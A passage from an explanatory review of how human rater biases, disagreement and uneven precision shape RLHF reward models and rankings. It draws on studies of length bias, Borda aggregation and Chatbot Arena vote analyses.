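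Raters' preference for longer answers is probably partly genuine. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want detailed explanations, which take more words, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for a longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which two methods of weakening the link between length and reward also made reward models worse at predicting people's preferences. The failure rate more than doubled on requests where raters favoured the longer answer.

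Researchers can test whether raters like a feature or use it as a shortcut by asking about something that taste shouldn't affect, as Hosking and colleagues did with factual errors. Their attention check produced a similar result. Workers reported more factual errors in answers written for a different request, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression influenced the more specific judgements. If so, many features besides confidence could distort a rater's view of the facts.

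Researchers could also tell raters what they missed. Suppose a rater chooses the longer of two medical answers, and a researcher then points out that it gives the wrong dose. If the rater switches, the first choice didn't reflect considered judgement. A rater who values detail most may keep the original choice. The experiment would need a second group that judges the pairs again without new information, because many raters change their minds anyway.

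Researchers could also give raters either one minute or ten for the same pairs and compare how often they chose the answer with more headings when it was worse. If raters like headings for their own sake, the time limit shouldn't matter much, because they can see headings at a glance. But if they use headings as a substitute for checking the content, headings should influence them more when they have less time to check.

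Researchers can also record what raters read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimates which words raters look at before they choose. In one comparison, a user asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties. The rejected answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The chosen one mentioned mayonnaise and mustard, and the rater's attention settled on that answer's odd remark that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. A record like this can show that a rater never reached a paragraph containing an error, but it can't show what the rater thought of the parts they read.

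### Shared working conditions

Raters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they work to the same quota or see the same kind of material. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, cite research showing that people are more prone to cognitive biases under time pressure. They did not test this on raters, and their own experiments use simulated biased labels.

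In the weighted-average model from the previous section, raters hurrying to meet a quota rely more on their prior expectations. If most raters in a pool expect the same thing, a quota could therefore shift the whole pool's labels toward it. Tiredness could have the same effect.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stressful or distressing work can also change what raters reward, which they call a rater state shift. They suggest that raters who also label harmful content may carry the strain over into comparing answers, or that the comparisons themselves may contain distressing material. They present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for an audit, and have not measured it. They also note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from preference labelling.

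Their paper makes five testable predictions with effect-size thresholds, though testing some of them requires companies' private data. The central idea is fairly easy to test with an experiment. A company that already rotates its raters between tasks could randomly assign some to label violent content first and others to do neutral work, then give both groups the same pairs of answers to compare.

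| What strain does to raters | Expected result in the strained group |
|---|---|
| Makes them careless | Choices move towards 50–50 |
| Changes each rater's preferences in a different direction | Individuals change, but the group average hardly moves |
| Changes their preferences in the same direction | The group average moves towards one kind of answer |

Only the last result would support a shared bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are particularly interested in answers that validate the user's feelings strongly and at length before turning to the problem, so a test should pay particular attention to them. If strain is the cause, the change should also fade after raters spend some time on other work.

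Outsiders would struggle to test this with existing data. Datasets often include timestamps, but they include rater identities less reliably and usually lack records of breaks, workload and what raters had already seen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore plan to audit the outputs of public models. This is more practical but much less direct, because a model might validate users heavily for many reasons, including that rested raters like validation.

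### When raters' leanings cancel

Community Alignment identifies its raters, and many of them labelled enough conversations for Movva and colleagues to estimate how much the coefficient b varies between people. The researchers assume that b follows a bell curve, whose average and spread (standard deviation) imply how many raters lean against the majority.

| Feature of the answer | Average b | Spread | Implied share leaning the other way |
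|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |
| Emotions and psychological well-being | −0.02 | 0.08 | 40% |

(Movva and colleagues' own estimate for paragraphs is 18%.)

Raters come closest to cancelling each other out on outdoor activities and emotions, where about 40% lean one way and 60% the other, but these leanings are so weak that they would matter little even if everyone shared them. The choice between paragraphs and lists divides raters most, yet roughly four in five lean towards lists, so the average still strongly favours them. The paper gives these figures only for the five most divisive and five least divisive features, so larger leanings that cancel out could exist among the features in between.

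Differences between datasets are larger. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favour answers that are critical and emphasise harms, while Community Alignment raters disfavour them. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowers an answer's chance of being chosen by 31 points, even though the other answer is often unsafe. HH-RLHF raters penalise answers that go along with violent or illegal requests by 14 points.

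Developers often train on a mixture of datasets, so some of these opposite preferences will partly cancel. How much they cancel depends on the number of labels from each source, not on which answers are better. Two groups can also have opposite preferences without either being wrong, since a joke that suits a comment thread may be out of place in an assistant's reply to a serious question.

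## When raters disagree, is it error or a difference in values?

When two raters choose different answers, one of them may have read carelessly. They may have understood the instructions differently, so that one looked for the most complete answer and the other looked for the one that was quickest to use. Or both may have read carefully and understood the instructions the same way, but wanted different things. Labels alone rarely show which of these happened, but the three explanations make different predictions.

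| Source of disagreement | The same rater, asked again | Raters from the same group | After clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some raters are less precise | Imprecise raters often change their choice | Agree no more than others, unless the groups differ in care | Little changes |
| Raters read the criterion differently | Most repeat their choice | Agree more if they had the same training | Disagreement shrinks |
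| Raters have different values | Most repeat their choice | Agree more if the group shares those values | Disagreement remains |

### What a repeated question reveals

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show how to use repeat judgements to measure stable differences between raters. They subtract the rate at which a rater disagrees with their own earlier choice from the rate at which two different raters disagree about the same pair of answers. If each rater has a personal probability p of choosing answer A, the result is twice the variance of p across raters, which is zero if all raters have the same p.

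Suppose a vote splits evenly, so that two different raters disagree half the time. If everyone is guessing, each rater also contradicts their own earlier choice half the time, and the difference between the two rates is zero. If half the raters always choose A and the other half always choose B, no one contradicts their earlier choice, and the difference is 50 percentage points. Raters might also all think the answers are equally good but have to pick one. This looks like guessing even when raters repeat the task, so developers can detect it only by offering a "tie" button. With one anonymous choice per rater, all three cases look the same, however many labels developers collect.

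A stable difference between raters can come from an individual rater's bias as well as from a difference in values. A bias that all raters share won't show up as a difference, because it affects everyone alike. Raters who remember their first choice when asked again will look more stable than they are. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated labels.

Existing figures can't fill the gap because they come from studies that used different people, answers and scales. OpenAI's InstructGPT raters disagreed with each other on 27.4% of comparisons, while participants in the three-day repeat test failed to repeat 32% of their choices. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a negative number, which the formula doesn't allow. A developer would have to measure both rates on the same pairs. If both were near 30%, 100 comparisons of each kind would give a margin of error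 of about 13 percentage points on the difference, so this is more practical for a whole category of questions than for a single pair.

### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets from 2024. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five raters scored each answer from 1 to 5. The paper counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless all of them reported ties or only slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

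Those rates don't show why the raters disagreed. If four raters each picked the pool's favourite 88% of the time, independently and without ties, random error alone would leave about 39% of pairs without a unanimous vote. Zhang's team therefore read samples of diverging pairs and sorted them by how the answers differed. The table gives the main categories, which can overlap.

| How the answers differed | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
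|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Interpretation of an unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Way of refusing the request | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences, not their mistakes. This is convincing when the request is unclear. For example, one user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one answer the chatbot introduced itself as a server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt. A careful rater could prefer either.

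It is less convincing for length, because the categories describe the answers and not the raters' reasons. Two raters may disagree about a long answer because one wants more detail, or because one mistakes length for quality. Even the "errors" row refers to the chatbot's mistakes, which some raters may have missed and others may have noticed but thought minor. Telling raters what they had missed, as in the test suggested earlier, could separate raters' mistakes from real preferences.

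### Reward models treat contested pairs as settled

Whatever the cause, a reward model should ideally give two answers similar scores when raters are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models don't do this reliably. In one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's combined scores, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 points where raters agreed, 1.34 where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 where most raters called it a tie.

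They also tested whether a small score gap could identify strongly contested pairs, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every label instead of the majority vote made the models less confident overall, but no better at finding contested pairs. This is probably because the models have to predict disagreement from the text of new answers. For instance, a large difference in length could produce a large score gap and also divide raters.

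Models that predict a spread of scores for each answer did somewhat better, with the team's own versions reaching 0.58 to 0.65. Replacing the raters with an AI judge didn't solve the problem either. On MultiPref, the judge named a winner about as often when raters disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). More recent work is more cautious about calling disagreement noise. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, fits a measure of uncertainty but doesn't assume it represents rater error.

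### Age, ethnicity and politics

If values explain much of the disagreement, people with similar backgrounds may agree more. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) looked for group differences through the HUMAINE project. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who each sent the same messages to two unnamed chatbots at once, then chose the better one or a tie, both overall and on four specific qualities. This produced 119,890 judgements of 28 models.

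Age made the most difference. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

A noticeable shift of 2.8 places out of 28 can reflect only a small difference in quality, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores. Even randomly formed groups would rank the models slightly differently. But chance probably doesn't explain the larger effect of age, because there were only three age groups, each with many people.

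Participants also chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have been judging answers to different questions. Topic choice may also explain why politics had a small effect, since about 72% of conversations were requests for information, where political values may have mattered little.

The share of ties rose from 9.7% among the youngest group to 12.5% among the oldest. Petrova and colleagues describe this as indecisiveness, but older participants may have cared less about the differences. HUMAINE compares the average preferences of groups and doesn't measure how often two people of the same age agree, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement between individuals is due to age. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits research participants and so has a commercial interest in showing that the choice of participants matters.

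### Strength of feeling

Raters who disagree may also differ in how much they care, which a binary preference label doesn't record. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A by 1 unit of benefit, and 40% prefer B by 3. If nobody makes a mistake, A wins 60% of the votes, but B's average benefit is higher by 0.6 units (0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1).

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so their labels train the chatbot to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

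Random error can preserve some information about how strongly raters prefer an answer. In the example with A and B, suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula and one unit of benefit equals one unit of log odds. A's supporters choose A 73% of the time, while B's supporters choose B 95% of the time. A gets about 46% of the votes, so B wins. If every rater became three times as precise, A would win with 57%. More careful raters would record more accurately which answer each person prefers, but their votes would contain less information about how much each person cares. *The Sign Estimator* makes the related criticism that standard training can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

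Rating scales may not solve this, because people use them differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which concerns aesthetic judgements, one rater gave extreme scores (1 or 5) only 10% of the time and another 81%. The second rater may not have felt more strongly. How long a rater takes to choose may also indicate the strength of a preference. It is also debatable how much strength should count. Averaging assumes that one person's unit of benefit is comparable to another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

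### Why pooled labels produce a Borda ranking

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they had. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled labels ranks options by their average chance of beating the others. This is a Borda ranking, named after a voting rule that gives candidates a point for each rival they beat on each ballot.

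The result follows from how training adjusts the scores. Training raises an answer's score if it wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it if it wins less often. The scores stop changing when each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Since a higher score means a better predicted chance against every opponent, the scores must end up in the same order as the actual average win rates, even if the model is wrong about individual pairs.

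*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. The votes imply the following win rates.

| Option | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52% | 35% | 43% |
| B | 48% | – | 57% | 52% |
| C | 65% | 43% | – | 54% |

C comes first in the Borda ranking because it beats A easily, although 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C. If A weren't an option, B would win. The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers developers include, even if nobody's preferences change. Another established voting rule puts A first, and a third puts B first, so the votes have no single obvious winner for a reward model to learn.

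The proof assumes unlimited labels, an equal chance of comparing any two options, and a reward model that can give each option any score. Real datasets, in which most answers are compared with only one other, don't meet these conditions, so the Borda ranking approximates what happens in practice.

If hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer's value, then under mild conditions a Borda ranking matches the order of average benefit. It can fail to match when some answers divide raters more than others, as information about the Pell Grant would. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a method that partly corrects for differences in preferences. If developers know that the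 same person gave two labels, they can use such pairs to estimate how much preferences vary between people and adjust for it.

Giving raters different instructions can have similar effects to differences in their values. In HH-RLHF, raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. Each group of raters may have followed its instructions well, but the combined model received no information about which instructions applied.

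### Finding hidden types of rater

Developers who want to serve groups with different preferences must first identify those groups. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that one pairwise choice per rater may not be enough to do this, even with infinitely many raters. If half the raters like long answers and the other half dislike them equally, votes on length split 50–50, just as they would if everyone were guessing. Asking each rater to pick the best of three answers reveals the difference.

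| Answer chosen | Everyone guesses | Opposed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 33% | 44% |
| Medium | 33% | 12% |
| Long | 33% | 44% |

The last column assumes that each step in length raises the log odds by 2 for half the raters and lowers them by 2 for the rest. With tastes opposed in this way, few raters choose the medium answer, because almost all of them prefer either the short or the long one.

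A theorem from econometrics gives conditions under which choices among three or more options can recover the full distribution of tastes. Each rater only has to name a favourite, but there must be infinitely many raters. Each rater's score for an answer must be a weighted sum of the answer's known features, and the answers must vary enough in those features. Raters' tastes must be unrelated to the prompts and answers they see, and extreme tastes must be rare enough.

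Pairwise choices can sometimes help distinguish error from a difference in values. The proof that they can fail uses two groups with exactly opposite tastes, and a less even split would leave some trace in the votes. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied pairwise choices from one person can reveal their tastes. But the number of choices needed grows with the number of features, so it would be very large for a realistic reward model.

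One simulation included two opposite personality types and a third type. Using three options raised accuracy for the opposite types from 52% and 55% to 58% for both, while accuracy for the third type fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the types already known reached 71% to 77%. Real raters would have to compare three answers at once, which could strain their working memory and make their choices less precise.

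### Should developers remove dissenting raters?

The argument for filtering out raters treats their disagreement as error. *Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) assumes that each pair has one true preference, which each rater reverses with their own probability, higher for worse raters. This makes sense for factual questions. A rater who often picks the program that doesn't run is making mistakes, and removing such raters makes the remaining labels more precise.

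But the same method can misclassify raters with a minority taste as careless. Suppose 70% of pairs have a clear winner and the other 30% depend on a taste that divides raters. Suppose also that careful raters choose their preferred answer 95% of the time, while a careless rater picks the majority's favourite 70% of the time.

| Rater | Agrees with the majority's preference | Repeats their own choice |
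|---|---|---|
| Careful, majority taste | 95% | 90.5% |
| Careful, minority taste | 68% | 90.5% |
| Careless | 70% | 58% |

Filtering raters by how often they agree with others would remove the careful dissenter before the careless rater. Having raters label the same items twice would identify the careless one, but it would also keep raters with a consistent bias.

Conitzer and colleagues warn that combining feedback in ad hoc ways could marginalise significant groups. They also argue that including diverse people makes it less likely that everyone overlooks something important, so filtering out dissent could make even factual labels less accurate. For example, if most raters trust a confident answer that gives the wrong dose, the few who notice the error will look like the worst raters, and removing them will strengthen the shared bias.

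There is still good reason to remove raters who make no effort. HUMAINE removed participants after three warnings for behaviour such as one-word or repetitive messages, regardless of which chatbot they preferred, and this affected less than 1.6% of the sample. Filtering by effort seems much easier to defend than filtering by agreement, at least where there is no correct answer to check against.

Developers can also remove contested pairs rather than raters. The public version of HelpSteer2, for example, omits pairs on which raters strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues, who otherwise defend disagreement, recommend removing such pairs from benchmarks that use AI judges. Removing them from training data avoids teaching a model the majority's taste as if everyone shared it, but it also discards pairs in which only some raters noticed a factual error.

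## Can raters who are merely imprecise still produce a wrong ranking?

If raters are imprecise but have no shift, the better answer still gets more than half the votes on every pair. Xing shows that a reward model may still rank the answers incorrectly, even when trained on many of those votes. A Bradley–Terry model combines votes from many pairs into one score per answer. If raters are much more precise on some pairs than on others, those scores can put a worse answer first.

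### Where precision and shift come from

In the theory of costly attention behind Xing's formula η + βΔ, a rater wants to pick the better answer but has to pay for the information needed to find it. The rater's goal is to maximise

expected payoff − κ × information

where κ is the price of attention and "information" measures how closely the choice depends on the facts. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer uses none.

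If the rater's best plan leaves some chance of picking either answer, the log odds depend on a precision β and a shift η. The precision equals 1/κ, so doubling the effort that attention takes halves the precision. The shift is the log odds of the rater's average choice across all the situations the rater thinks possible.

Suppose that, before reading, a rater thinks there is a 70% chance that A is better than B by one unit and a 30% chance that it is worse by one unit. Let κ measure how much effort careful reading takes. If A is in fact worse, the rater still picks it 30% of the time when κ is 0.5 and 84% of the time when κ is 1. When κ is above about 1.2, the rater stops reading and always picks A. A rater who thinks A and B are equally likely to be better doesn't shift toward either one as κ rises, and only becomes less precise.

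Xing doesn't claim that the theory proves the formula for real raters. We can set η to zero to see what imprecision can do by itself.

### When one score per answer can fit the votes

If each answer has one score, the log odds of A beating C must equal the log odds of A beating B plus the log odds of B beating C. For example, if raters pick A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, each preference has log odds of about 0.41. Raters must then pick A over C with log odds of about 0.81, or 69% of the time.

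Xing turns this into a test. Take any loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and add up the log odds. A set of scores can reproduce the choices exactly if and only if every loop sums to zero. In a loop, each score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

(a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a) = 0

Votes can fail this test even when no preferences are circular. If A beat C only 60% of the time in the example above, the loop would sum to 0.41, but the majorities would still rank the answers A, B, C. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) notes that preferences become circular only when the part of the log odds that scores can't reproduce dominates the part they can.

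Passing the test doesn't show that raters are unbiased. Labels pass if raters are equally precise on every pair, but they also pass if raters give each answer a fixed bonus. Labels usually fail if precision varies between pairs.

Developers can still fit a Bradley–Terry model to votes that fail the test, and the fit will produce a set of scores. The same problem affects direct preference optimisation. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses that method when no score differences can match the log odds.

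### Three answers in the wrong order

Xing's example has three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Raters have no shift, but their precision depends on the pair. In the table, ε is any small positive number.

| Pair | True difference | Precision | Log odds | Votes for the better answer if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | 52.5% |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 52.5% |
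| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 62.2% |

Imprecise raters could produce a wrong ranking if three answers explain a tax rule, and A is the best but uses dense legal language. B and C are both in plain English, but C contradicts itself halfway through. Raters can easily see that B is better than C. They struggle to compare A with either, so they pick A only slightly more than half the time.

The loop sums to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no scores fit exactly. When the log odds are small and developers compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately the set of scores with the smallest total squared error. With C's score fixed at zero, this means choosing a and b to minimise

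(a − b − ε)² + (a − ε)² + (b − 5ε)²

Setting the derivative for each score to zero gives two equations:

2a − b = 2ε

2b − a = 4ε

The solution is a = 8ε/3 and b = 10ε/3. B ranks first, although A is better and wins the majority against both other answers.

The fit misses each of the three log odds by the same amount, 5ε/3. It makes A's lead over C too large and B's lead over C too small, and it puts B ahead of A by 2ε/3. Scoring A and B equally would avoid the reversal but increase the total squared error from 8.3ε² to 9ε².

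B ranks above A because raters can see B's advantage over C clearly, while A's larger advantage over C hardly affects their votes. This happens even though neither the individual raters nor the pool as a whole favors B. If ε is 0.1, B wins 54.9% of its votes on average and A wins 52.5%. More labels would only make the fit more likely to produce this wrong order.

With equal numbers of votes on each pair, B overtakes A when the following is true:

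(B's vote share against C) − (A's vote share against C) > (A's vote share against B) − (B's vote share against A)

The left side is 9.7 percentage points and the right side is 5.0. Xing reports that the reversal persists at ε = 0.4, where A beats each of the others with about 60% of the vote and B beats C with 88%. It disappears at about ε = 0.63, where A's share is 65% and B's share against C is 96%. At that point, B's share against C can barely rise, while A's lead over B can still grow.

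The ranking also depends on how often developers compare each pair. If they compared B with C less than a third as often as each of the other pairs, A would come first. Raters whose precision on each pair stays the same can therefore produce either ranking.

### When the order survives

Imprecision alone does not reverse a ranking. Suppose some raters are more precise than others, but each rater is equally precise on every pair, and every pair gets the same mix of raters. The pool's chance of picking one answer over another, F(Δ), then depends only on Δ, the difference in quality between them. F is the average of the individual raters' curves, which all rise with Δ, so F rises too.

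Suppose A is better than B. A has a larger advantage over any third answer, so it beats that answer more often than B does, and it wins more than half its comparisons with B. A's average win rate is therefore higher. A balanced Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by average win rate (the Borda ranking), so it places A above B. In a balanced fit, this order can reverse only if raters' precision varies from pair to pair.

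The votes can still fail the loop test. Suppose half the raters have a precision of 0.2 and half have a precision of 2.

| Difference in quality | Votes for the better answer | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 79.0% | 1.33 |

With true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the loop sums to 0.92 + 0.92 − 1.33 = 0.51 instead of zero, but the fitted order is right. A failed test is therefore not evidence of a wrong ranking.

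Precision can vary with difficulty, as in the tax example, or with which raters judge which pair. Suppose careful raters compare B with C, perhaps because those answers are in their specialty, while hasty raters handle both comparisons involving A. Each rater's precision is the same on every pair they see. For small log odds, B overtakes A once the careful raters are more than four times as precise as the hasty ones. Assigning raters to pairs at random would prevent this.

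Even with random assignment, the ranking can be wrong if developers compare only some pairs. Suppose that, in the half-and-half pool from the table above, B is one unit better than D, D is one unit better than C, and A is 2.1 units better than C. If raters compare only B with D, D with C, and A with C, the fit places B 1.84 above C and A only 1.35 above it, so it wrongly ranks B above A. This happens because the pool's votes exaggerate the two small differences between B and C relative to the one large difference between A and C. Real preference datasets leave out most pairs, so this case may matter in practice. If every rater had the same precision, one set of scores would fit the log odds exactly, and the missing pairs wouldn't matter.

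In *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, Zhang and Chen (2025) describe the underlying condition more generally. Under weak stochastic transitivity, the better item wins at least half its comparisons. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the best of three items must also beat the worst at least as often as it beats the middle one, and at least as often as the middle one beats the worst. Xing's example meets the weak condition but not the strong one, because A beats C less often than B beats C.

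Zhang and Chen simulated a case in which the better item wins 75–85% of comparisons within a group of similar items but only 65–75% between groups. With 500 items and 250,000 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model put 5.4% of pairs in the wrong order. Their own method, which searches for the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons, got 0.3% wrong. When the votes followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the Bradley–Terry model did better, with 1.8% of pairs wrong compared with 3.0% for their method.

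Their method guarantees the right order only if every rater is more likely to pick the better item than the worse one, so the guarantee no longer holds if a shift is large enough to reverse a rater's choice. The method also ranks a fixed list of items, whereas a reward model has to score answers that nobody has rated.

Zhang and Chen also ranked tennis players. Rafael Nadal won 24 of his 40 matches against Roger Federer. Their method ranks Nadal higher, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks Federer higher. Either order could be reasonable, since a player may do well against one rival and less well against others. In Xing's example, the reversal is clearly an error only because we know the true rewards.

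### Do Chatbot Arena votes fail the test?

To test whether real votes fit one set of scores, Xing examined 57,477 comparisons of 64 language models on Chatbot Arena. Xing removed ties (31% of the comparisons), then dropped pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group left had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

Xing measured the cyclic share, which is the share of variation in log odds (measured as a weighted sum of squares) that no set of scores can reproduce. Randomness in the votes produces some cyclic variation even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted model for comparison.

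| | Cyclic share |
|---|---|
| Actual votes | 4.2% |
| Average of the simulations | 2.5% |
| Level that 5% of simulations exceeded | 3.5% |

About 0.8% of the simulations had a cyclic share as high as the real one (p = 0.008). This is fairly good evidence that one score per model doesn't fit the votes exactly, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits per vote, and Xing estimates that more than half of that is sampling noise.

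The result depends partly on how researchers treat ties. Chatbot Arena has counted a tie as half a win for each model, one of the methods that *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares. When Xing counted ties this way, the evidence weakened to p = 0.06, and it was no longer significant when the analysis also included pairs with fewer votes. Half wins pull all the log odds towards zero and may hide a real effect, but a result that depends on this choice is less secure.

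Xing is also cautious about the cause, because the votes combine many prompts and many people, and Chatbot Arena chose which models to compare. Differences in taste could produce the same pattern, as could a pool that mixes precise and imprecise raters. As shown above, such a pool can fail the test and still rank everything correctly.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested more directly whether precision varies between pairs. They used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models and added a multiplier to the Bradley–Terry formula:

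log odds of choosing A over B = k × (A's score − B's score)

They set k to 1 for models from different companies and estimated it for related models. A k above 1 means the votes are more one-sided than the gap between the scores implies.

| Relationship between the models | k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the same model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Different sizes from one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
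| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, whereas their results against other models imply a win rate of only 60.3%. Related models also tied more often, so people either called them equal or had a relatively clear favourite. Counting ties as half wins reduced the multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

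Bakshi and colleagues see this as evidence against Xing's attention account, which they take to predict less decisive votes when two models are hard to tell apart. Their objection is fair if similar answers are harder to compare, but such answers may be easier to compare because the rater has fewer differences to weigh. That is why B and C were easy to compare in the tax example, and similar wording was associated with more decisive votes in the Arena data. The results therefore support the claim that precision varies between pairs more than they support any explanation of why it varies.

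This variation also seems to do little harm to the leaderboard. When the researchers corrected for it, no model moved more than three places and no two related models swapped order. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, so the multipliers affected only a small part of the data. The multipliers are also far below the fourfold difference needed in the three-answer example with careful and hasty raters.

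Reward models could be more vulnerable than Chatbot Arena's rankings, which average each model's performance over thousands of prompts and so may smooth out large differences in difficulty. A reward model has to compare individual answers, and a subtle error in a long medical answer is much harder to notice than a reply in the wrong language. Bakshi and colleagues found some sign of varying precision in a dataset of human preferences between summaries. When the same model had written both summaries, votes were 1.17 times as decisive as the scores implied, but this result did not hold when only the training part of the data was analyzed.

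### A task with a known right answer

In preference data, researchers usually don't know how much better one answer is than another, so they can't measure precision directly. Xing's other case study avoids this problem with data from a 2017 visual experiment. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true difference on every trial.

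Each additional level of difference raised the log odds of a correct choice by 1.14 on average across participants. Individual values ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so the most precise person was six times as precise as the least precise. Attention may explain some of this range, but eyesight and effort probably do too.

Suppose that, in the three-answer example, the least precise participant judges both pairs involving A, the most precise judges B against C, and the answers are one level apart. B narrowly overtakes A, because its vote share against C is 22.6 points higher than A's, while A's winning margin over B is 22.1 points. A sixfold difference between raters can therefore cause a reversal, but only if the assignment of raters to pairs is close to the worst possible one.

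The same data also show something like a shift. For the same true difference between the bars, the log odds of choosing a bar were 0.91 higher when a participant looked at it for a second longer than the other. Looking longer at a bar may make people more likely to choose it, or they may look longer at the bar they are about to choose. Participants also took longer on closer comparisons, so response times give a clue about difficulty that the choices alone don't.

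Judging angles is much simpler than judging answers, and the meaning of "closer to the target" is clear. The experiment shows that people's precision can differ greatly even on a clear task, but not how much it varies among raters of AI answers, or whether companies assign those raters to pairs in a way that would produce a wrong ranking.

### Why labels can't separate reward, precision and shift

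Suppose 60% of a large pool of raters choose A over B. The log odds of choosing A are about 0.41, and the following explanations all fit this result equally well.

| Explanation | Shift (η) | Precision (β) | Difference in quality (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better and raters can see it | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| A is much better but the difference is hard to see | 0 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| The answers are equally good but A is longer | 0.41 | 1 | 0 |
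| A is worse but looks more thorough | 0.91 | 0.5 | −1 |

More votes would make the estimate of 0.41 more accurate, but they wouldn't show which row is right. Comparing A and B with other answers doesn't help, because each new pair can have its own precision and shift. Xing proves that any set of rewards, even the true ones in reverse order, can fit the votes perfectly with some set of shifts. A larger reward model trained on the same labels would have the same problem.

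If developers knew that there were no shifts, they could tell from the majority on each pair which answer is better, although not by how much. They could then find the right order in Xing's example by looking at the three majorities instead of fitting scores. But they cannot confirm from the labels that the shifts are zero.

Even then, finding the majority preference can take many labels when precision is low. Suppose a developer knows that A is either better or worse than B by one unit and wants at most a 5% chance of picking the wrong one. By Xing's formula, this takes at least 4 labels if the precision is 1, at least 325 if it is 0.1, and more than 32,000 if it is 0.01. Dividing the precision by ten multiplies the minimum by about a hundred. More labels can correct random error in principle, but the hardest comparisons can require too many to be practical.

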